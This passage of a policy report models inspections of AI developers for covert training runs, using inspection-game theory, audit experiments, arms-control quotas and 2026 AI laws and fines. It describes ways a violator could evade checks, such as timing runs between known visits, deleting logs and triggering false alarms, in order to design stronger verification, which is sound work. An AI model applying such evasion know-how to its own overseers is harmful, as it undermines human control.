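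| First, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Second, high fine | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Second, low fine | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Inspectors looked less often when the fine was high, as Tsebelis would expect, but the change was much smaller than theory predicts. Theft fell by about 20 percentage points in both experiments, although theory predicted no change. A heavier penalty therefore seems to deter even when the inspector can't commit to an inspection rate in advance.

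In the first experiment, inspections under the high fine were frequent enough that a theft lost the thief about 3 to 5 points on average, yet people stole more than a third of the time. Under the low fine, a theft gained about 2 points on average, but people chose not to steal roughly 40% of the time. The higher fine reduced theft, but by less than it would have if people had simply maximized their average points.

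Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this with simulated players. Each player remembers how often it has met an inspection or a theft, works out whether stealing or inspecting is worthwhile, and then mixes the answer with random noise. Without noise, the simulated players' average behaviour matched the theory. The simulated players that behaved most like the humans gave the noise about half the weight.

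That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predicted theft rate was 50%, which coin-tossing would also produce. Every observed inspection rate was either between the prediction and 50% or close to 50%. Payoffs with a predicted theft rate of, say, 10% would have been a harder test, but Rauhut and Junker varied the payoffs that widely only in simulation.

People might get closer to the theory with practice, but probably slowly. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) analysed 196 subjects in the same kind of game, using a standard learning model in which players respond to what their opponents have done so far, and found that they learned slowly. A developer considering its first covert run would have had no practice, though it could hire people who know the theory.

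Who collects the fine also matters. In Leipzig, an inspector earned 10 points for catching a theft, whatever the thief had to pay. If the inspector collects the fine, a higher fine makes inspections more profitable, and theory predicts fewer violations. With an inspection cost of 5, raising the inspector's income per catch from 10 to 20 should cut the violation rate from 50% to 25%. If the inspector has to pay a bonus to people found complying, violations should rise, because inspections that find no violation cost more. With a bonus of 5 and the original income of 10, the violation rate should rise to 67%.

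*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines and bonuses of this kind in an experiment and found that fines were effective. This agrees with the Leipzig result that penalties reduce violations, but it is weaker evidence on the paradox, because here the standard theory also predicted this result.

In the newest version of the game, both players are AI models. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to solve programming problems and another to decide when to check the answers. In their basic model, the solver's rate of bad answers depends on the auditor's rewards and not on the solver's own penalty, as in Tsebelis's game. They therefore had a third program adjust both models' rewards throughout training. This cut false answers on coding problems by 52% compared with their best alternative. The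 method is for training models and provides little evidence about companies, but the remedy is similar to Maschler's, in that someone above the auditor has to give it a reason to keep checking once violations become rare.

### Auditing every village road

Participants in laboratory experiments on theft risk only a few euros, whereas the officials studied in Olken (2007), *Monitoring Corruption*, could steal from a project worth about $8,900, more than their village's usual annual budget. The study covered 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken picked some of the villages at random, and before construction began, the study's staff told a planning meeting in each one that an audit was certain. The government audit agency later confirmed this by letter.

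To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig core samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel had gone into them. Other surveyors collected local prices and wages. The missing money was the difference between what the village claimed to have spent and what the road should have cost.

The threat of an audit reduced the missing share of spending on the road from 27.7% to 19.2%. This is a fall of 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a third, but its size is uncertain. The standard error is 4.4 points, and one way of adjusting for differences between areas reduces the effect to 4.8 points. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the effect was about 9 points under every adjustment. The estimates of the missing share depend on how much material is normally lost in building a road, which he estimated by building four short test roads.

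The audits worked even when they came after the money was spent. The auditors visited one village in each audited area during construction and the rest only after the engineers had measured the roads, and both groups of villages improved by similar amounts. Officials needed to believe that someone would come, and the early audits were meant to convince them. The result is encouraging for checks of stored AI records, which also happen only after the work is done.

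Officials facing a certain audit still failed to account for almost a fifth of the money, and the difficulty of proving theft may explain why. In the terms used for inspections that miss a run, a certain inspection fails to deter when its chance of proving the violation is below 1/(1 + b). The auditors' findings were informative, since villages with worse paperwork scores also had more money missing. Auditors reported some problem in 90% of villages, but they mostly found broken procedures, such as a badly kept expenditure ledger (50% of villages) or improper tendering (38%). A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

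Inspectors of a data centre could easily end up in the same position, with a gap in the activity logs and a developer who blames a software fault. An agreement could make an unexplained gap a violation in itself, with a penalty that doesn't require proof of what the chips were doing. The penalty would have to be heavy, or a developer with a valuable run to hide would delete the logs and pay it.

Olken's data also allow a rough test of whether the penalty matters. The auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, so a village head up for re-election soon had more to lose. In audited villages with an election in the next two years, the estimated missing share was only 6%. The audit rate was the same everywhere, so this fits the theory that b matters as well as the chance of an inspection. But Olken didn't assign the elections at random, so these villages might have differed in other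 ways.

Some of the dishonesty may have moved to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on it for pay in audited villages than in unaudited ones. For comparison, only 30% of all households had someone working on it. Officials may have hired people they trusted to do good work, but Olken found some evidence of nepotism. A developer whose declared data centres were certain to be inspected would likewise have more reason to use undeclared ones.

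He also tested whether villagers could help monitor the officials. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it also included anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average effect on missing money was small and not statistically significant. The comment forms helped when schools distributed all of them, which kept the village government from steering the forms to its supporters. This is an argument for whistleblower channels that AI developers don't run themselves.

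### Random visits and chosen ones

The most direct test of adding random inspections took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator, which normally chooses which factories to visit. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised experiments, the sample was 960 highly polluting plants. The trial randomly assigned 481 of them to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 to be inspected as usual.

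Each plant in the first group was certain to be visited in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of a visit in each later quarter. This averages 2.98 visits a year, about the same as the three in the examples above. Each quarter's draw was independent, so a plant could not use past visits to predict later ones. Because the first-quarter visit was guaranteed, a plant that broke the limits all year was certain to be inspected at least once.

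The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspect the added inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year, but it may visit the plants it expects to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the trial, they estimate that inspecting a plant the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as inspecting one chosen at random.

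This counts against spreading visits evenly, but it doesn't contradict the theory. Targeting also works better in the games with several sites, and von Stengel's schedule covers only when to inspect a single party. The Gujarat trial changed where the regulator went as well as how often, and most of the extra visits went to plants the regulator would have thought unlikely to be the worst polluters.

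It is also unclear whether visits had enough consequences to deter plants from polluting. Indian regulators can close a plant or cut off its electricity, but J-PAL notes that they use considerable discretion over when to do so. If a visit to a moderately dirty plant rarely leads to a penalty, doubling such visits will have little effect. The theory predicts that extra inspections will have no effect when the effective penalty ratio is too low.

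The threefold advantage of targeting comes from a regulator that, according to Duflo and colleagues, had poor information on pollution, so even rough signals can be valuable to an inspector of AI developers. Parshall's screening of electricity customers for hidden clusters is this sort of targeting, and without it the inspector would be drawing from millions of buildings instead of 235,000. But a covert developer can learn which signals attract inspectors and choose a site that doesn't produce them. Some visits should therefore go to sites that look innocent, if only to make that disguise less reliable.

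Random inspections appeared more effective in a California study. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a comparison of 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't drawn. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

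Both groups had faced the threat of a visit, so those figures measure the effect of receiving one. In the game with a fixed budget, a visit makes the next violation safer for the violator, but here behaviour improved after a visit, probably because employers don't want accidents and an inspector can point out hazards they had overlooked. The California result might apply to a developer that has sloppy records or has misclassified a run, but a covert training run is deliberate, and I wouldn't expect a visit to reform a developer that is cheating on purpose.

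### A timetable everyone knows

Many air-quality monitors in the United States run only one day in six, on a calendar published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite images to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution over the monitored areas was about 1.6% lower on the days when the monitors ran. The gap was largest when an area was in danger of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the improvement.

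Zou's 1.6% gap is better evidence that people use a published timetable when they have a reason to than of how much a developer would gain from one. Most pollution is hard to move from Tuesday to Wednesday, because people still drive to work and power stations still have to meet demand. By contrast, a developer that can pause its training software could move all of its prohibited work to unwatched days. Burnat and Davidson's simulated company, which knew the audit dates and adapted to them, escaped every audit.

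The larger gap in risky periods also suggests that stakes matter, because the response grew when a bad reading would have had worse consequences, even though the schedule stayed the same. If developers behave similarly, a predictable schedule will look harmless in ordinary years and fail when a covert run is most tempting.

### Few developers and one valuable run

An average reduction in violations is useful to a regulator of roads or factories. If audits reduce theft by a third across hundreds of villages, for example, the public gets better roads. But an inspector of frontier AI may be watching five developers for a single violation, and reducing the chance of that violation by a third would leave most of the danger.

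The Leipzig thieves are a particular worry here because a schedule that relies on rare inspections and a severe penalty gives little protection against people who don't work out the odds. With three visible inspections in twelve months and b = 9, the inspector comes in January only 9.3% of the time, which is enough to make a run in January no better than waiting. A developer that misjudges the odds and starts anyway will escape 90.7% of the time. If there were a 10% chance of such a mistake, the chance of a successful run in January would be about 9%, which is higher than the 6.6% chance that a committed inspector runs out of visits before December.

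More frequent inspections are more robust because they catch developers who misjudge their chances as well as deterring those who judge them carefully. At b = 9, six visits at random times hidden from the developer would catch half of all one-month runs, whatever the developer believed about its chances. An inspector unsure how rational the developer is therefore has a reason to schedule more inspections than deterrence alone requires.

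Higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A company considering a run worth billions would presumably study the schedule more carefully than a student playing for a few euros. But a leader who believes that the company or the country must win a race may ignore the penalty, and there would be too few other violators for that leader's behaviour to average out.

None of these studies varied the value of a violation while holding the inspection schedule fixed, the comparison most relevant to von Stengel's result. A laboratory experiment could do this cheaply. Subjects would play twelve rounds against a computer that draws three visible inspections with the right weights, and each could commit one violation, worth 1 point to some and 10 to others. With a penalty of nine times the reward, both groups should gain at most 6.6% of the reward on average. With the same schedule but a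 fixed penalty of 9 points, the subjects with 10 points at stake should violate in the first round and gain about 82% of the reward. If those subjects also violated early under the proportional penalty, the inspector would have to take the value of the run into account.

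## Observed practice: inspection quotas in arms control

Unlike a factory owner, a state can refuse to admit inspectors, which is why arms-control treaties fix the number of visits in advance.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

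The American number was at first closer to a calculation. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified papers, officials agreed in May 1960 to ask to inspect 20% of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, or about 20 a year. Seismologists could estimate the number of tremors, but seismology did not require inspecting 20% of them. A year earlier, officials had discussed 100 inspections a year, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission had doubted that even 100 would be quite enough.

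By late 1962 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections. William Foster, the head of its arms control agency, thought six would be acceptable when official policy was still ten, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. President Kennedy then authorised him to settle for five. New research gave some support for the lower numbers, because it had found fewer small earthquakes on Soviet territory than the Americans had assumed.

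Khrushchev did not claim to have calculated the two or three inspection visits he offered. A note in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963) quotes his reply that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering the visits only to reach agreement.

The one-month game shows roughly what the numbers meant. If 20 inspections covered 20% of the tremors, there were about 100 tremors a year. We assume that inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test.

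| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one test | Penalty ratio needed to deter one test | Chance of catching a series of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 4 | 68% |
| 7 | 7% | 13 | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 32 | 14% |

Whether seven inspections were enough therefore depended on what a government would lose if it were caught, which seismologists could not measure. Inspectors could have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also have failed to recognise a test when they reached the site. Dresher's 1962 game came out of the same debate, as did the statistician John Tukey's work on how to choose the most effective inspections.

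The negotiators also considered a quota covering several years. In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy said he could accept either a multi-year quota or an annual one with unused inspections carried forward. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from April 1963, put the Western offer at about 30 inspections over seven years.

This idea may have been better than the negotiators realised. With three visible inspections a year and a penalty ratio of 9, von Stengel's inspector had about a 49% chance of running out of inspections early at least once in ten years. If the same 30 inspections form a single ten-year quota, the chance of running out before the last month is about one in a million. At a ratio of 4, the chance falls from 92% to about 3%. Inspections left over from a quiet year could be used in a busy one, so the inspected side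 would have to accept that some years might bring many more than three.

Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where verification didn't require inspectors on the ground. It left underground testing legal.

### What the missile treaties allowed

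The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an inspection quota in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) reproduces the treaty's text, and the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* includes the protocol with the detailed inspection rules. New START, in force from 2011, limited long-range weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) summarises its inspections.

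| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year for each side | 20 for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years | 18, of which 10 were Type One and 8 Type Two |
| Sites | Declared missile bases and support sites, and former ones | Type One: bases with deployed weapons. Type Two: sites with only non-deployed ones |
| Notice | At least 16 hours before the inspectors landed | Short notice for Type One |
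| Choice of site | By the inspectors, who named it 4 to 24 hours after landing | By the inspectors, who also chose one missile for a warhead count |

Some of the assumptions in von Stengel's game fit these treaties well. Each side had a fixed number of visits, both knew that number, and the inspected side saw every visit. The INF Treaty set quotas for each calendar year, with no provision for carrying visits forward. Each side could carry out only one quota visit to a current site at a time, much like the game's limit of one inspection a month.

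Inspection counts under New START were public. An official table, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012), shows that by 18 October 2012, with about three and a half months of the treaty year left, the United States had used nine of its ten Type One inspections and Russia had used seven.

Von Stengel's inspector would usually have kept more visits in reserve. If the dates had been drawn at random, the Americans would have had one or no Type One visits left by then in only about 15% of years, and a schedule designed for a heavy penalty would make that even rarer. One year is weak evidence, and the inspectors also wanted to check data at many bases. But there is no sign here that they held visits back to deter a winter violation.

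That may not have mattered much for missiles. A state that put extra warheads on its missiles in November would gain little unless it kept them there, and in February the other side would receive ten new Type One inspections. A covert training run is different because the developer keeps the finished model. The three-month run on 30,000 chips could begin after the last visit of one year and finish before the first visit of the next. An annual quota copied from New START would therefore deter a covert run less well than it would deter a hidden stock of missiles.

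The assumption that an inspection always finds a violation is a poor fit for Type One visits, which each checked the warheads on only one missile. If five of the fifty missiles at a base carried too many warheads, a visit to that base would have a 10% chance of finding a violation. Even if a visit were certain, it would then deter only if the penalty were more than nine times the reward, as in the games with missed violations.

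Comparing quotas by number of visits can therefore mislead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended New START's 18 inspections against the 28 allowed by its predecessor, START I, partly because inspectors had 35 sites to cover instead of 70. On those figures, visits per site rose from 0.40 to 0.51 a year. The centre also quotes a claim that this rate had almost doubled. That is true only if each Type One visit counts as two, because each one checked data that had previously taken two inspections.

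The INF inspectors also had to give at least 20 hours' notice before naming the site. Once they named it, the inspected side had one hour to stop moving treaty-limited missiles and launchers out, and the inspectors had nine hours to arrive. Twenty hours would be long enough for a developer to stop a training run and delete the files, but not to remove 30,000 chips unnoticed. An AI inspector who gave similar notice could still count chips, but would need activity logs that the developer couldn't erase.

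Neither side faced a fixed penalty for a violation. The INF Treaty let the parties discuss suspected violations in a commission, and either could withdraw with six months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were in danger. A violator therefore had to guess how the other side would respond, as in Gan's model of a pause. The INF inspection quota fell from 20 to 10 over time, although a hidden missile might have become more valuable once the other side had destroyed its own.

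The INF Treaty supplemented inspection visits with other checks. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and check what left its gates, and Soviet inspectors could do the same in Utah. (AI companies have begun to admit resident inspectors too.) The treaty also barred both sides from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding missiles from them. For up to three years, each side could ask the other six times a year to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at a base for certain longer-range mobile missiles. The other side had to comply within six hours and leave the missiles on view until twelve hours after the request.

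A quota also works only while the inspected side lets the inspectors in. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the United States and Russia extended the treaty in 2021 for five years. But inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

### Inspections tied to what a site could produce

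The IAEA checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the agency's central task as detecting the diversion of significant quantities of material in a timely way. The agency sets a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly follow the conversion times that Avenhaus and Krieger use in their games with a deadline.

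Inspection effort also depends on the quantity of material. The standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s caps routine inspection of a large plutonium plant at 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the number of kilograms the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. A plant with 400 kilograms can therefore receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and one with 1,600 kilograms up to 1,200. The cap rises with the stakes, but less than proportionally. Because the formula measures the stakes by the amount of material, inspectors don't have to estimate how much a particular government wants a bomb.

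A similar rule could work for AI, with chips in place of plutonium. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 96 days on 30,000 H100s and 29 days on 100,000. To be sure of visiting during such a run, an inspector would have to go to the first site about every three months and the second about every month. A site with 1,000 chips would take almost eight years, so it would hardly need visits unless it could combine its chips with those of other sites. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could finish in two days, so it would need permanent monitoring. The inspector could set this schedule without knowing what the model would be worth, but the rule would need revising whenever better training methods made smaller runs dangerous.

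Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared chemical plants, paying more attention to those that handle more dangerous chemicals. Any member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory. In principle, this matches effort to the stakes better than any quota, because a state that fears a serious violation can request an inspection at once.

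No state has ever used this right. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University analysis, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) explain that states tend not to request such inspections when a great power backs the violator.

An unused inspection can still deter, like the visits von Stengel's inspector holds back, but only if a would-be violator believes it might happen. If the chance of a challenge against some member had been even 10% each year, the probability of 29 years without one would have been only about 5%. A would-be violator with a powerful ally can reasonably assume that its own chance of being challenged is close to zero.

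### How hidden programmes come to light

The IAEA had been inspecting Iran's declared nuclear facilities for years when, in August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret plant at Natanz, which turned out to be for enriching uranium. Inspectors visited the plant the following February. They also asked to take samples at a workshop in Tehran where they suspected Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran delayed for months and renovated the building, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted the tests.

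The exiles revealed where to look and the inspectors established what had happened there, and neither would have been as useful alone. The INF Treaty is a more disputed example. Its inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, the evidence came from American intelligence. Russia denied the charge.

Two cases can't show what share of violations come to light this way, and nobody can count the programmes that stayed hidden. But they suggest that a model with only scheduled visits leaves out an important risk to the violator. A tip from an employee doesn't use up the inspection budget, so the developer can't escape this risk by waiting until the visits run out. Suppose the inspector has no visits left, the penalty ratio is 9, and there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the run before it finishes. The developer's average gain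 is then 0.9r − 0.1 × 9r, or zero, whereas von Stengel's inspector can never quite eliminate that gain with a fixed number of visits.

A government can try to lower that chance by threatening its own engineers. Smuggled chips or purchases abroad may still reveal an AI training run, as procurement documents did in the case of Shenzhen University.

### Access and secrets

Khrushchev had a reason to keep inspectors out even if he never meant to cheat. According to Burr and Montford, he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable precautions against spying on the way to a site, but it would have been hard to keep inspectors from learning anything about the surrounding country. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than it seems.

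The INF Treaty dealt with this by limiting what inspectors could do. They could look at a missile and measure it from the outside but couldn't take it apart. The inspected side escorted them throughout and took the photographs itself, using the inspectors' cameras. Inspectors could open a container only if it was large enough to hold a banned missile, and even then certain launch canisters for permitted missiles stayed closed. These rules worked because a missile is large and easy to count. An inspector looking for AI training runs may need to know what the chips computed, and a full record could reveal the training method.

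Daley makes this conflict the main lesson for AI. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let inspectors monitor them. Neither side's progress would be limited, but each would have warning of what the other was doing. He accepts that data centres are fairly visible and that cryptography might allow inspectors to check what chips are doing without seeing the details. But he argues that progress on one verification problem can worsen another. Better AI analysis of monitoring data, for instance, would catch more violations but also reveal more secrets. If the parties restrict the data to prevent this, the remaining uncertainty gives domestic opponents a reason to demand more access.

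The conflict is real, but its size depends on the measurement. A power meter on a building reveals no code or data, while re-running stored work exposes much more unless it is done in an isolated facility. An agreement could use meters everywhere and re-run work only in cases the meters leave unclear.

Panda and McKeon worry more about governments that plan for the worst case. They think politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. The test-ban record supports their view of nuclear verification. Eisenhower's officials were prepared to accept an imperfect system that gave a "reasonable level of deterrence", while conservative senators insisted on one without gaps. Panda and McKeon advise against worst-case thinking but recommend doing the technical work early, so that it is ready if the politics change. They also object when AI researchers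 confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian programmes inside a country with verification between rivals, where inspectors can't count on the government's help.

In a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other directly in 95% of bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. Those institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. These frequencies show which arrangements states were willing to sign, but not whether they caught violators. For a multilateral AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor things like power grids, chip exports and cloud use. It would also send inspectors to investigate anomalies and make routine visits to the most important sites.

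Staffing would be difficult because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn an estimated $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Uppsala, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The organisation would also have to revise its procedures every year or two as the technology changed, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 have largely lasted.

These proposals differ most over how an inspection should start. In Daley's example, a joint secretariat asks for access when the evidence suggests a violation. Under the Uppsala proposal, some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically. This would avoid the need for one state to accuse another, which has kept the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections unused. But it would also send inspectors after false alarms, and Parshall's grid detector would produce millions of those a month. Even with much better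 detectors, the organisation would probably have to decide what share of alarms to inspect, the same question the test-ban negotiators faced with unexplained signals. A violator might also set off harmless alarms on purpose to keep the inspectors busy.

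## Observed practice: AI audits and penalties in 2026

The European Union and three American states have adopted laws for frontier developers, but none gives inspectors a quota of surprise visits like those in the missile treaties. The laws mostly require companies to disclose risks and maintain safeguards. They don't prohibit training runs, so a developer can usually train a model of any size without breaking them.

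### Who may look, and when

The EU has the widest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office is meant to proceed in steps, starting with requests for documents and information. Under *Article 92*, as published by the Commission, the office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. Its request for access must state the reasons and set a deadline for the company to provide it.

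The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators request the same access as the company's own employees to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The company then knows that an evaluation is under way but not what the evaluators are testing, so it can't easily adjust the model to pass.

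But the Commission has to request access to a particular model, and it won't know about one produced by a covert run. The secret model may also have been trained on different computers from those that host a declared model. The EU's power is closer to the challenge inspections of the chemical weapons treaty than to a quota of routine visits, because somebody has to suspect something first.

| Law | Who checks the developer | How often | Notice | Maximum fine |
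|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, or experts that the Commission appoints | When information is insufficient or a serious risk needs investigating | A request with a deadline | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No inspector or auditor | The developer reports on internal risks, normally every three months | None needed | $1 million, then $3 million |
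| California, SB 53 | No inspector or auditor | The developer publishes its own reports | None needed | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor that the developer hires | Once a year from 2028 | The developer arranges the audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York and California have no inspection budget, so any deterrence must come from other sources, such as whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists whistleblower protections among the law's main provisions, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees covered by the law can sue over retaliation. Illinois has similar protections, but they centre on staff who handle the risk of safety incidents. An engineer who only kept the chips running would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

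Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the result. The developer has to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on its models. The auditor might come across a covert run, but has no duty to account for the developer's chips.

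A developer could also refuse the audit. The maximum fine for a first refusal is $1 million, the same as for any other first violation. Refusal would attract attention, but possibly less than the discovery of a secret model would.

Six companies have made further, voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start without them.

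### How a training run could break these laws

The closest thing to a ban on undeclared training is a filing requirement. In New York and Illinois, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) may not develop a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) without a current disclosure statement. But according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts and does not cover its training runs, so a company that has filed one can start any number of runs.

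A company that hasn't filed faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 30,000 chips about 96 days, so the penalty for the whole run would be $96,000, less than the release price of three of those chips.

A stricter limit might come from the developer itself, because the state laws punish a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If a company's framework promises not to train beyond a certain size until it has tested some safeguard, a secret run above that size would be a violation, and the state could fine the company for it. But the company may change its framework, including this limit, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Having to justify the change in public may restrain it somewhat.

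### What the fines do to the penalty ratio

The example run used earlier is worth $10 billion to the developer, so a fine of $1 million gives a penalty ratio b of 0.0001. The EU's fine depends on the company's turnover in the previous financial year, so the table shows two invented companies with turnovers of $20 billion and $400 billion. All the values are illustrations, not estimates for any real company or run.

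| Value of the run | b with a $1 million fine | b with 3% of $20 billion | b with 3% of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 0.6 | 12 |
| $10 billion | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| $100 billion | 0.00001 | 0.006 | 0.12 |

The largest possible EU fine is 20 times as large for the bigger company as for the smaller one, although the run is the same. This is odd for deterrence, because a small, fast-growing company may have the most to gain from one successful model. Growth also reduces the fine relative to current turnover. If a company's turnover triples in a year, 3% of the previous year's turnover is 1% of the current year's.

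Suppose an inspector makes one visit a year, in a month drawn at random, and the developer sees the visit. For a run of one month, von Stengel's formula gives an expected gain of 11r/(12 + b). With b near zero, this is about 11/12 of the reward.

| Fine for a run worth $10 billion | Penalty ratio b | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.0001 | $9.17 billion |
| $600 million (3% of $20 billion) | 0.06 | $9.12 billion |
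| $12 billion (3% of $400 billion) | 1.2 | $8.33 billion |

An audit on a known date deters less than a random one, because the developer can train in any of the other eleven months and expect the full $10 billion, whatever the fine. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could avoid this weakness if the auditor checked records for the whole year and the developer couldn't alter them. The Illinois act requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents and audit reports, but not logs of what their chips computed.

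Longer runs are easier to catch, but the penalty needed to deter them is still very large. One random visit has a 25% chance of falling within a three-month run. If the developer can't see the visit, deterring the run takes a penalty of three times the reward, or $30 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover would reach that amount only if the company's turnover were at least a trillion dollars.

The inspector can draw a month at random without knowing what a run is worth, but only because these fines are too small relative to the reward to affect the schedule much. Von Stengel's schedule does not depend on a run's worth if penalties are proportional to the reward, and these fines are not. With one visit a year, however, the chance of a January visit is 1/(12 + b), where b is the penalty ratio. That chance is 8.33% for the $1 million fine and 8.29% for the $600 million fine.

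Even the figure of 11/12 makes the state laws look stronger than they are, because it assumes that a developer who is caught loses the model, and these laws provide only for fines. If the developer keeps the model and pays a $1 million fine, one random inspection a year costs it an average of $83,333 out of $10 billion, and a guaranteed inspection would cost it the full $1 million.

A company can also pay the penalty and continue training. New York and Illinois cap the penalty for each violation after the first at $3 million, which is 0.03% of the value of a $10 billion run.

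New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California also started from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For the example run, a $10 million fine would have raised b from 0.0001 to 0.001, so the cut made little difference to this problem. The fines better suit the violations they were written for, such as publishing a safety report late, which may gain a company very little.

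*Article 101*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires EU fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. However, fines cannot exceed the 3% limit, and no fine within that limit will deter a sufficiently valuable run.

### Losses beyond the fine

The loss from a market ban grows with the value of the run. *Article 93*, also from the European Commission, lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings.

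The ban still takes away only part of the reward. Suppose Europe accounts for a quarter of the $10 billion the model would earn. Even if it were certain to be caught, a company with a turnover of $20 billion would lose $2.5 billion in sales and pay up to $600 million in fines, leaving it at least $6.9 billion ahead.

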